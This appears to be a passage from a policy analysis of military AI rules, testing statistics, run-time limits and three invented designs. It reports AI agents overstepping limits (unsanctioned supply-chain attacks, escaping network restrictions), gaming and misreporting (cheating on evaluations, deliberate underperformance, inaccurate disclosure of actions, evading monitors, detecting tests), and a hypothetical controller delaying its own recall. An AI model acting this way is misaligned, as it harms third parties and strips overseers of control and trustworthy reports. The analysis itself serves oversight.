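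JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the section was still in the bill the full committee approved. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. In mid-November, committee staff from the two chambers were still negotiating a compromise, and the bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress doesn't finish one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

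The Senate committee's version covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Covered systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not detail what that judgment would involve. A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, would write into law a definition of semi-autonomous weapons much like the directive's.

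The opposing view is that software that applies no force should have its own rules. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats decision support and weapons as cases with distinct challenges. There are also practical reasons to regulate them separately. A limit on how long an engagement lasts has little relevance to a program that sorts intelligence reports, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not realistically approve every update to it. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planning software needs congressional oversight, but that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily.

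A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is a good reason to hold commanders rather than programs responsible for decisions, but a weaker one for leaving programs out of the directive, because a commander responsible for an attack still needs to know whether the program's recommendation is sound. Separate rules could provide that assurance if they were specific enough.

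### The rules that apply to other software

The law of war and the rules of engagement apply to an attack whether or not software proposed it, but they bind the people who plan and order it. The Pentagon also has to review the legality of new weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want legal reviews to be mandatory for decision-support systems too, treating them as a "means or method of warfare", which suggests that such reviews are not routine now.

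The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles apply to the department's "AI capabilities" in general, so their requirements for defined uses, testing and deactivation cover planning and cyber agents too. But these agents don't go through the senior review.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 applies to AI across national security. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes it as requiring AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agent that resisted correction would fail this requirement even if it controlled no weapon. The memorandum also called for a governance policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorization act requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. This framework could apply to the models inside planning agents.

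Other recent rules on software are narrower. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September and requires people to review and approve any changes AI makes to safety-critical code. It governs how developers write software, not what an agent may do in service. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a 28 September memo on defences against drones spares systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. This makes sense for a microphone that detects propeller noise, but less sense for software that identifies hostile aircraft for a gun crew.

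NATO's principles cover "AI applications" and the Political Declaration covers "military AI capabilities", so both apply to targeting and cyber agents as well as to weapons, but neither is legally binding. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters, so the alliance now has to apply its principles to its own targeting software.

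## Can testing show that an agent will stay within its limits?

A written limit is useful only if someone can check whether the system stays within it. All three policy texts rely on testing for this, but NATO's principles and the Political Declaration leave the choice of tests to each government. Directive 3000.09 gives more detail in Section 3, a single page that covers every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review.

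### What Section 3 requires

Weapons must go through verification and validation. Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether that specification suits the job. If the specification requires a loitering munition to give up after 40 minutes and it always does, it passes verification. It could still fail validation, because 40 minutes may be long enough for a military convoy to leave a car park and civilian buses to replace it.

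The directive also requires developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests take place while engineers can still change the design. In operational tests, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions that resemble war, including enemy interference. Systems with AI must prove robust "according to design requirements", so a vague requirement can make the test easy to pass. Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the AI using new data. Reprogramming helps engineers correct mistakes, but each correction produces software that nobody has fully tested.

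The required analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour is hard because conditions can combine in so many ways. Suppose ten conditions could matter, such as fog, jamming or a second drone nearby, and each is either present or absent. That gives 1,024 combinations, which a simulator might run in an afternoon. With 30 conditions there are more than a billion, so testers can only sample them and may miss a combination in which two harmless behaviours interact dangerously.

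After the initial operational tests, the service must collect data from the weapon and test any further changes, as the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

### A weapon with five operating states

When the software changes, testers must look for new operating states. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". In a simple weapon, this could be just its current mode. A *state transition matrix* shows which states the system can move to from each state.

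A loitering munition might have five states. It can wait on its launcher with the warhead disarmed (Standby), fly to its assigned area (Transit), circle there looking for radars (Search), dive at one (Attack), or disarm itself and crash on empty ground (Abort).

| From | To Standby | To Transit | To Search | To Attack | To Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Transit | No | – | Yes | No | Yes |
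| Search | No | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Abort | No | No | No | No | – |

Testers can trigger each of the seven permitted changes and try to force each of the 13 forbidden ones, for example by giving the munition a false position during Transit. They can also use the matrix to check whole sequences of changes. If *M* is the matrix with 1 for "Yes" and 0 everywhere else, each entry of *M*^*k* counts the routes between two states that take exactly *k* changes. The shortest route from Standby to Attack takes three changes, and every route to Attack goes through Search.

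Suppose an update adds a sixth state, Evade, in which the munition dodges gunfire. The matrix gains ten entries, and engineers have to decide on each one. If they allowed a direct change from Evade to Attack, the munition could attack something it came across while evading fire outside its area. Under Section 3, the new state needs its own tests, and the change to the matrix "may require" new operational tests of the whole weapon.

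The matrix controls when the munition may attack but not what it attacks. In the Search state, a neural network might decide which objects look like radars. Two munitions with identical matrices but different versions of that network could choose different targets, so testers also need to examine behaviour within each state.

An agent built on a language model has no comparable list of states. Its state includes everything it has read, the notes it has saved and the programs it has written. Even a 100-word note drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^400 possible versions, though most would be nonsense. Engineers could group the agent's states into Plan, Act and Report, but then Act would cover both sending a timetable and breaking into a network.

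Such an agent can also extend its own abilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Two OpenAI models, given only an objective, broke into a simulated company network, partly by building or repairing their own tools. Section 3 requires new tests after "changes to the system" but does not specify whether those include changes the system makes to itself in the field.

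### What a clean test record supports

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A weapon that has completed 300 trials without a failure may still fail up to about 1 per cent of the time. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so they would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same bound.

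Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 missions can be high for an army. An army that sends 1,000 armed vehicles on ten missions each should expect one failure at that rate, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. The senior review requires a standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, but it doesn't specify a number.

The cost of 30,000 trials depends on the system being tested. If each live trial used up a $50,000 munition, the munitions alone would cost $1.5 billion. Software agents are much cheaper to test. In AISI's network test, the median run of the model GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 about $5 million. A simulator can also make weapons testing cheap, but the bound then applies to the simulated weapon rather than the real one.

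Trials also have to be independent. If the weapon nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, running each of ten scenarios thirty times provides little more evidence than running each one once. Testers also need to recognize failures, including cases where the agent succeeded by an unacceptable method. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities.

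### When the bound does not hold

The 3/*n* bound applies only when the weapon is used under the same conditions as the tests. Suppose a weapon fails 0.05 per cent of the time in open country and 10 per cent of the time in towns. If all 300 trials take place in open country, there is an 86 per cent chance of seeing no failures, which would support a bound of 1 per cent. If 30 per cent of its wartime missions are then in towns, where it was never tested, the overall failure rate is about 3 per cent.

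Testers don't always know what conditions they have created. Help Net Security reports that AISI meant its models to attack the simulated network from outside, but a misconfigured router let them reach the protected services directly. AISI disclosed the error among its caveats. If nobody had noticed it, readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which defences the models could beat.

An enemy makes the problem worse by deliberately looking for failures, and it can use any it finds repeatedly. If one camouflage pattern in a million caused a weapon to misidentify an ambulance as a missile launcher, testers running 30,000 trials with random patterns would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

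OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its most capable model at the time, describes a set of tests in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model read. The model resisted 99.79 per cent of the attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of failing, an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker would also learn from each failure.

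Finally, a system may behave differently because it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the routine of an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Engineers programmed that deception, but a capable model may detect signs of a test without anyone intending it to. In April 2026 AISI described putting an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent inferred which organization was running it and the identity of one staff member.

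If an agent recognizes 90 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, only about 30 of 300 clean trials are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Testers cannot reliably correct for this because they don't know what share of the tests the agent recognized. Six days after publishing its report, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also found that Astra could underperform in tests without being caught when told to do so.

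### Agents that left their authorized scope

The best recent evidence on whether capable agents keep to written limits comes from cybersecurity tests of commercial models. None of these models was a military system, and a weapon would normally have far fewer actions available. But the test instructions named the networks the agent was allowed to attack, which is much the same kind of limit as a use envelope.

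*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of three OpenAI models. The researchers gave each model a hard challenge in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. They measured how often it attempted a supply-chain attack on outsiders, which means planting malicious code in public software. They had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity.

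GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rates might have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while the model was stuck at an early stage.

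Clearer instructions made Astra much more likely to stay in scope. The researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often led it out of scope and added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Because one explicit sentence prevented most of the violations, this is good evidence for requiring "explicit, well-defined uses". However, Astra still carried out full attacks in 8 per cent of runs despite an unambiguous instruction, which is evidence that such a requirement is not enough.

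Astra requested permission for a specific action at least once in 82 per cent of runs in those ten scenarios. The only answer was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Directive 3000.09 includes the option of asking the operator for input, but this protects people only if somebody is there to answer and the machine cannot mistake some other message for consent.

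The 29.2 per cent rate is probably not a good guide to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to elicit this behaviour. Astra also sometimes justified an attack by reasoning that the target was simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may have driven some of the attacks. But the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence of a simulation was wrong. In one case it claimed that a 64-character code had 63 characters and was therefore fake. The instructions did not permit attacks on simulated outsiders either.

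OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for Astra. Both rankings may be correct, because the scenarios differed. If a ministry saw only one of them, its choice of the safer model would depend on which one it saw. A score of zero should also be reported with the number of runs, since zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent.

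A model may also stay within its limits only because breaking them is too difficult. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later AISI study, compared several companies' models in similar simulations. Most of them sometimes took unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. When a model did not complete an attack, its written reasoning sometimes cited the limits or the harm and sometimes cited practical barriers. If a run ends because the attack was too difficult, the model looks compliant in the results, but a more capable version might complete the attack.

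These studies followed a real incident. AISI says that in July 2026 it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. Some of the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the permitted networks but never explained what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers. That is a fair objection, but the Pentagon also wants agents for work that requires access to live systems.

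Two months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because the model did not keep to its limits. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization or on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, which matters for any testing that relies on a system's own account.

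Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the same model had become less likely to stop before a task was complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent in scope while letting it push through obstacles. A military would face the same difficulty, since it wants weapons and planning tools that keep working despite setbacks. A contractor that trains an agent to persist may also be training it to treat a limit as an obstacle to overcome.

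### Who does the testing?

The directive divides responsibility for testing among several offices. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental tests and measures of reliability. The chief AI office issues guidance on testing AI in weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials, approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes, and judges whether weapons under the director's oversight have met those standards.

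The Pentagon has turned some of this into detailed guidance. In December 2024 it issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In February 2025 it followed with a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. Unlike Section 3, the manual covers more than weapons, so it can apply to software the directive leaves out.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from about 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The argument has some merit, because the military services have their own test organizations, which run most of the trials. But the services also want the weapons they are testing, and Congress created the office in 1983 to provide a judgment independent of the people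 buying them.

The cuts matter for Section 3 because several of the duties it sets depend on that office. Section 3 requires data collection after the initial tests, extra tests for a new operating state, and new trials after a change to the transition matrix, all "as directed by" the director. A small staff that also covers aircraft, ships and missiles may direct less of this work. The services would still have to test their weapons, but they would have more freedom to decide how much testing is enough.

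### Limits that work while the system runs

Engineers can respond to the statistical problem by building a mechanism that stops a system when it is about to exceed its limits. They then don't have to prove that the system would never exceed them on its own. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried software that calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, takes over from the pilot and pulls up. The software uses the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and a map of the terrain, so it doesn't need to predict what the pilot will do.

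Such a mechanism can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. The chance of a breach is the chance that the agent attempts one, multiplied by the chance that the mechanism fails to block it. If the agent attempts no breach in 30 trials, testers can put an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the chance of an attempt. If they then stage 3,000 attempts and the mechanism blocks them all, they can put an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the chance that it fails. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of a breach, with about a tenth of the trials needed without the mechanism. The confidence is somewhat lower, at least 90 per cent instead of 95, because either bound might be wrong.

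This calculation is least reliable when an agent looks for gaps, because it may find one that testers didn't try. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI halted the training run and paused similar work. The company resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting off access is cruder than filtering it, but it leaves fewer gaps.

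Run-time limits work best on quantities a machine can measure, such as position, elapsed time and the number of shots fired. The worst case for a munition with one small warhead and a timer is easy to calculate. A rule that detects a misleading message to an officer is much harder to write, because the agent would be sending the message through a channel it is allowed to use. Engineers would have to restrict an open-ended agent mainly by deciding which networks, accounts and munitions it can reach.

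Monitoring can catch some of what fixed rules miss. OpenAI monitors its internal use of Astra with a system that alerts staff, who can stop the work. That may be fast enough for a task that takes 15 hours, but a ship's crew with 83 seconds to stop a missile could not wait for someone to read an alert. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. AISI has warned that both monitoring and sandboxes could become less reliable as models improve, according to Help Net Security.

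Directive 3000.09 contains parts of this approach. It requires a weapon to end an engagement or request input, which is a run-time limit, and the senior review checks that monitoring is in place before fielding. But the directive doesn't require the mechanism that enforces a limit to be separate from the software it restrains. If one neural network both selected targets and checked whether they were inside the permitted area, a single error could cause both functions to fail.

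A military can also field a system in stages. It might begin with 100 missions over empty sea, then allow 1,000 near a coast if nothing goes wrong, and only later permit use near towns. Each stage limits the harm from a failure and provides evidence from real use, which is harder for an agent to mistake for a test. OpenAI similarly restricted Astra's use within the company for an initial period before expanding it internally.

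The directive permits staged fielding but does not require it. Evidence from one stage also carries over poorly to the next, because a commander can learn little from a clean record over empty sea about how the agent will behave over towns. An enemy that has found a weakness also has good reason to save it for a war in which the whole fleet is in use, rather than exploit it during the early stages.

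## How would the clauses apply to a bounded weapon, an open-ended weapon and a planning agent?

This section compares what the clauses would do by applying them to three invented designs. Each resembles something that armed forces have bought or asked for.

Design A, the radar hunter, is a loitering munition. An operator sends it to a square 10 kilometres on each side, where it circles for up to 30 minutes and searches for signals from one type of air-defence radar. A neural network on board recognizes the radar's signal, and the munition dives at the source. If it detects no such signal in 30 minutes, it disarms itself and crashes on empty ground. The operator can also cancel the mission by radio. The Israeli Harpy, a similar weapon, could already find and destroy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and Tan considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

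Design B, the swarm controller, is software that commands 600 armed drones. Its engineers have set it to maximize enemy losses across a whole theatre of war until a commander recalls it. Its score rises with every tank, gun, truck and soldier the drones put out of action, and it chooses where they fly, what they attack and when they wait. CSIS expects software to direct hundreds or thousands of drones at once and eventually to make its own decisions at every step from finding a target to striking it.

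Design C, the campaign planner, is a general-purpose agent built on a large language model. Commanders have told it to plan a campaign and keep revising the plan so as to win. It reads intelligence, supply and personnel records and drafts orders, but it controls no weapons, and officers approve each order before anyone acts on it.

The radar hunter is bounded in all four dimensions of open-endedness because it has a goal it can finish, a time limit, few means and a small domain. The swarm controller has no ceiling on its score, no end date and a whole theatre as its domain, but it can only move drones and fire their weapons. The campaign planner is open-ended in all four dimensions, because it can nearly always improve its chance of winning a little and its orders can use anything the force owns. However, an officer must approve those orders before they are carried out.

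| Test | A: radar hunter | B: swarm controller | C: campaign planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All three texts apply; senior review required | All three apply; senior review required, unless officials treat it as planning software (contested) | NATO's principles and the declaration apply; the directive probably doesn't (contested) |
| Limits of time and area | Meets them | Contested: each strike ends, but the mission doesn't | No such limits apply |
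| Well-defined use | Meets the requirement | Contested: explicit but very wide | Contested: states a result without listing means |
| Detecting unintended consequences | Contested: it senses only radar signals | Contested: mistaken strikes count, other harm may not | Contested: harm may come from several approved orders together |
| Deactivation | Meets the requirement unless the enemy jams the radio (contested) | Contested: a late recall raises its score | Contested: easy to switch off, hard to do without |
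| New review after a change | Probably required for a new type of radar | Contested: depends on the wording of the first approval | No senior review; some duties to keep testing (contested) |

### The radar hunter

An operator sends the radar hunter against a type of radar rather than a particular one, so it counts as an autonomous weapon. No exemption covers its use of explosive force in an attack. The most closely bounded of the three designs therefore needs two rounds of senior approval, while the campaign planner needs none. Approval might be hard to get. Tan writes that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorize any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, although the Pentagon has not said so directly.

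The radar hunter could fail the test on unintended consequences. Under the *Governable* principle, the Department of Defense designs AI capabilities that themselves possess "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". The radar hunter can't see, so if the enemy has parked a radar beside a clinic, the munition will dive at the radar just as it would in an empty field. Taken literally, the principle would rule out this simple munition, while a language model would come closer to meeting it because it can at least recognize the word "clinic".

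It makes more sense to credit the ability to the munition and its crew together. The operator can check recent images of the square before launch, and the half-hour limit leaves little time for the scene to change. The directive gives this reading some support because senior reviewers judge the risk to non-targets from a weapon's design and concept of employment together. The NATO wording is easier to meet, because applications need only "allow for" the ability.

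Jamming creates the other difficulty. If the enemy blocks the radio, nobody can deactivate the munition for up to 30 minutes. Engineers could make it crash whenever it loses contact, but then any enemy with a jammer could defeat it. The timer limits the harm, but the directive also requires testing against realistic countermeasures, and jamming is among the most obvious. An off switch that works only without jamming is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

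### The swarm controller

A service that wanted to avoid senior review might describe the controller as planning software and its drones as semi-autonomous, arguing that each drone attacks only what the controller has selected. CSIS is worried about such readings. It argues that the Pentagon's definition depends on what a system does, but people still apply it to the drone or missile and overlook the software that controls it.

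The text already requires the operator who selects a semi-autonomous weapon's targets to be a person, so a software controller and its drones together count as an autonomous weapon. Scharre says of the glossary's definition of an operator, "No need to worry about bots controlling bots!" An explicit sentence about software would still help, because a programme office initially decides how to classify its own product.

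The requirement to detect unintended consequences covers some of the harm the controller might do. Striking ambulances, for example, would be an unintended engagement. But suppose 100 of its drones are guarding a supply road. Each drone might destroy one enemy vehicle a month while guarding the road and four while hunting, so the controller reassigns the guards to hunting, and the enemy destroys the next convoy. The controller has used no force against the wrong target, and its score counts only enemy losses. The *Governable* principle is broad enough to include the lost convoy, but the controller can detect the loss only if someone has given it a way to do so.

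The score also gives the same points for attacking a soldier who has surrendered as for attacking one who is fighting, although the law of war forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. A competent legal review should find this defect. Engineers could fix it by deducting points for such attacks, but the controller would still be just as open-ended.

Deactivation is hard to judge because a controller that responds to every recall signal it receives could still choose a flight pattern that delays the signal. Suppose the swarm destroys 40 vehicles a day, and one pattern puts its relay drones behind a line of hills, so that a recall order would arrive six hours late. If the controller predicts a recall, it can gain ten more destroyed vehicles by choosing that pattern. Testers on an open range would not see the delay, because the signal would arrive at once, and they would record a working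 off switch.

Whether a change in a system's use needs a new review depends on what the officials first approved. If they approved the radar hunter for one type of radar, sending it against a very different type would change its target set and probably require a new review. If they approved the controller for "enemy forces and equipment in the theatre", a service could add artillery, trains and command posts without one.

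### The campaign planner

The directive probably doesn't apply to the campaign planner, because the planner is not a weapon. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent, including one that is only software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Taken literally, this definition would still exclude the planner, because officers approve its orders. But CSIS also describes the proposal more broadly, as covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the planner but might also include a program that schedules fuel for bombers, so anyone adopting the proposal would have to choose between the two descriptions.

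The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* applies either way, including its measure on senior oversight of high-consequence applications.

Officers can approve every order and still miss an unintended consequence. A planning agent might draft one order that moves tanker trucks to a new depot, another that closes a road for repairs and a third that reserves the only railway for ammunition. Each order has a sensible reason, and a different officer signs each one on a different day, but together the orders cut off a town's food. The texts call for an ability to detect such effects, but approving orders one at a time does not provide it. Speed makes the effects harder to detect, and NDTV reports that the Pentagon, in its new targeting doctrine, expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations".

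An officer can close the program in seconds, but by the sixth week doing so could leave units without fuel or air cover, because the plan may consist of thousands of linked orders that no one on the staff has followed from the start. A plan that only the software can manage might score well, since its users would be slow to replace it. None of the three texts mentions keeping the staff able to carry on without the software, though a careful official could count that as part of the ability to deactivate it.

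NATO's principles and the declaration require testing across the life cycle. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the planner's supplier would need the government's approval to swap in a new model. But if the planner moved from defending a river to seizing the far bank, no clause would require another review, and only the officers who approve its orders could object.

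### The argument that the texts exclude B and C

The table's rows on time and area limits and on defined use matter most to whether the texts exclude the swarm controller altogether.

The directive's clause on time and area requires a timeframe, and "until recalled" doesn't set one. On Scharre's reading, the department can't field an autonomous weapon without bounds on time and area, so the controller as specified would fail the clause.

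The clause can also be read more narrowly, as a limit on individual engagements, and each of the controller's strikes is over in minutes. Those who favour exclusion can argue that this reading would leave the clause with almost no effect, since any strike ends when the warhead explodes, but it would still stop the radar hunter from circling for a day while civilians moved into its square. The narrower reading is closer to the clause's words, though Scharre's suits its purpose better. Scharre led the drafting of the 2012 directive but not the 2023 revision, so his view carries weight but doesn't settle the matter.

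The exclusion argument is stronger when it combines the requirement for a defined use with the requirement for testing. The defined use determines what testers examine, so a use arguably isn't well defined if it is so broad that they can sample only a tiny part of what the system might do. The same argument applies to the campaign planner. It also holds under NATO's principles and the declaration, which pair the two requirements in the same way.

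In reply, a contractor could point out that no weapon has ever had complete test coverage. The directive's standard is "sufficient confidence", and the declaration's is "appropriate and rigorous" testing. Both leave the amount of testing to officials. One official could reject the swarm controller for insufficient evidence, and another could accept it on the same evidence without breaking any rule.

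Supporters of exclusion can also cite the rule on modified weapons, which Scharre calls "a particularly consequential addition". The rule depends on officials being able to describe a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected countermeasures. They can't fully describe the missions of a controller that invents its own tactics, so a strict official might conclude that nobody can properly approve it.

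But the wording of the rule works against them, because it concerns modified versions of a weapon and their intended missions, environments and targets. When the controller starts attacking bridges because trucks have become scarce, its engineers have modified nothing, and its intended missions are the same as before. The rule therefore applies when a military service changes its plans for a weapon, but it is doubtful whether it applies when the weapon finds new ways to carry out the old plan.

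The argument loses most of its support when applied to the campaign planner, because the clauses on engagements and modified weapons belong to a directive that probably doesn't cover it. The remaining support comes from the requirement for a defined use, the duty to detect unintended consequences, and the declaration's statement that military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Officers who approve each order formally meet that last condition, even if they understand little of the plan.

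### The argument that they do not

The opposing argument starts from the fact that no clause mentions a system's objective. The clauses limit engagements, uses, tests and controls. A service that wanted the swarm controller could therefore leave its code and its score alone and rewrite the papers:

- Timeframe: 90 days, which the commander may renew.
- Area: the theatre, a rectangle of 500 by 400 kilometres.
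- Use: destroying enemy forces and military equipment in that area.
- Constraints: the rules of engagement and a list of protected sites.
- Deactivation: an encrypted recall signal that crews test every month.

On paper, the rewritten controller has the same kinds of limits as the radar hunter. Its area is 2,000 times larger and its 90-day limit is 4,320 times longer than the hunter's half hour, so the product of area and time is 8.64 million times greater. The directive sets no maximum for any of these quantities. Even on Scharre's reading, the controller is no longer unbounded.

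One reply is that the limits have to match what commanders and operators intend, and that nobody can really intend particular engagements across 200,000 square kilometres three months ahead. This is a fair objection to a careless approval, but the directive does not require intentions to be specific, and commanders do form broad ones, such as wearing down an army over a season. The three approving officials could insist on a specific intention, but that requirement would come from them rather than from the directive, and their successors could relax it.

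The phrase "well-defined" is also less restrictive than it sounds. In mathematics, a function is well defined if it gives exactly one value for each input, however many inputs there are. A score of ten points for a tank and one for a truck is well defined in this sense, and more exact than most orders officers write for one another. Software can't maximize a score unless somebody has defined it precisely.

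Those who favour exclusion can answer that the texts require a defined *use*, and that a score is not a use because it specifies what the controller will try to obtain but not what it will do. This seems right, and it gives an official good reason to ask for a list of tasks and means. The texts would support that request, but they would equally support a colleague who accepted "destroying enemy forces" as the use.

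The clauses barely cover resource gathering or side effects that fall short of an unintended engagement. Suppose the campaign planner asks for access to fuel records, then personnel files, then the email of allied headquarters, each time with a plausible estimate of how much the access would improve the plan. No clause in the three texts requires an officer to stop approving these requests. The directive's rules on tampering and cybersecurity protect a weapon from intruders, but they don't protect other systems from the weapon.

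Ordinary security rules fill part of this gap. Military networks restrict who may read what, and an administrator would have to approve each request. But an administrator usually decides only whether a user is entitled to one set of records, and nobody in that process is responsible for deciding whether an agent with forty separate permissions has become too powerful.

The deactivation clause requires that operators be able to switch a system off, but a system can have a working off switch and still have an incentive to prevent its use. The best defense of the clause is that operators don't truly have an ability if the system can take it away. The swarm controller would clearly fail that test if it jammed its own recall signal, but the failure might show only in the field. A requirement about incentives would let an official reject the design after reading how the controller is scored, without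 waiting for it to block a recall.

The latest American definitions do not add such a requirement. Under the White House memorandum, a system is steerable if people can influence its inner workings so that it pursues the goals they choose. The memorandum does not limit those goals, so the swarm controller would count as highly steerable if it pursued enemy losses exactly as its engineers told it to. Controllability is also defined as an ability of the operators, who must be able to monitor a system and its outcomes and correct it when necessary. The memorandum does call for the updated directive to favour AI systems that "respect the chain of command". If the update turned that into a requirement for each weapon, an official could use it to reject a design that achieves more of its goal when it is recalled late.

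On balance, the clauses' wording better supports the reading that allows these systems. If officials followed Scharre, the swarm controller in its original form would fail the time limit, but adding a map and a date would fix that. The campaign planner would fail only if officials gave "well-defined" a stricter meaning than any of the texts states. Officials could cite several clauses to refuse either design, but if they wanted to approve one, they could probably satisfy every clause with careful documentation.

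### What an explicit limit would say

A rule on objectives would need to do more than ban open-ended ones, because an agent with a finite goal can keep acting to raise its probability of success. Research on ways to limit how much effort an agent puts into its goal suggests what the rule should contain.

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that deliberately avoids picking the best action. It starts from a set of actions that people already trust, such as the plans that experienced staff officers would draft. It ranks them by score and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*. If *B*(*a*) is the probability that the officers would choose action *a*, then the agent's probability satisfies

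*P*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*)/*q*

With *q* = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among the officers. The expected harm from one decision is therefore at most ten times that of an officer's decision, even for kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure. If one in a million of the officers' plans involved poisoning a reservoir, at most one in 100,000 of the agent's plans would. A maximizer has no such bound, because it will choose the one-in-a-million plan every time if that plan has the highest score.

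The bound weakens as the agent makes more decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance that it poisons at least one reservoir could approach 10 per cent. An agent of this kind therefore also needs an end date, and the officers whose plans it copies need to plan well.

Other research deals with how agents gather resources. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalized an agent for actions that changed its ability to reach other goals, compared with doing nothing. Gains counted as well as losses, so acquiring broad new powers lowered the agent's score. They tested the method in small simulated grids, which are far simpler than a war. A penalty on every large effect would suit weapons badly, since armies buy them to have large effects, but a penalty on the agent's own gains in power is easier to adapt.

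One sentence that uses these ideas would be:

> A military AI system may use means that its approval does not list only if its objective states both a level of success and a time at which the system stops. No system may be able to improve its result by delaying its own correction or shutdown, or by gaining access or resources that its operators did not assign.

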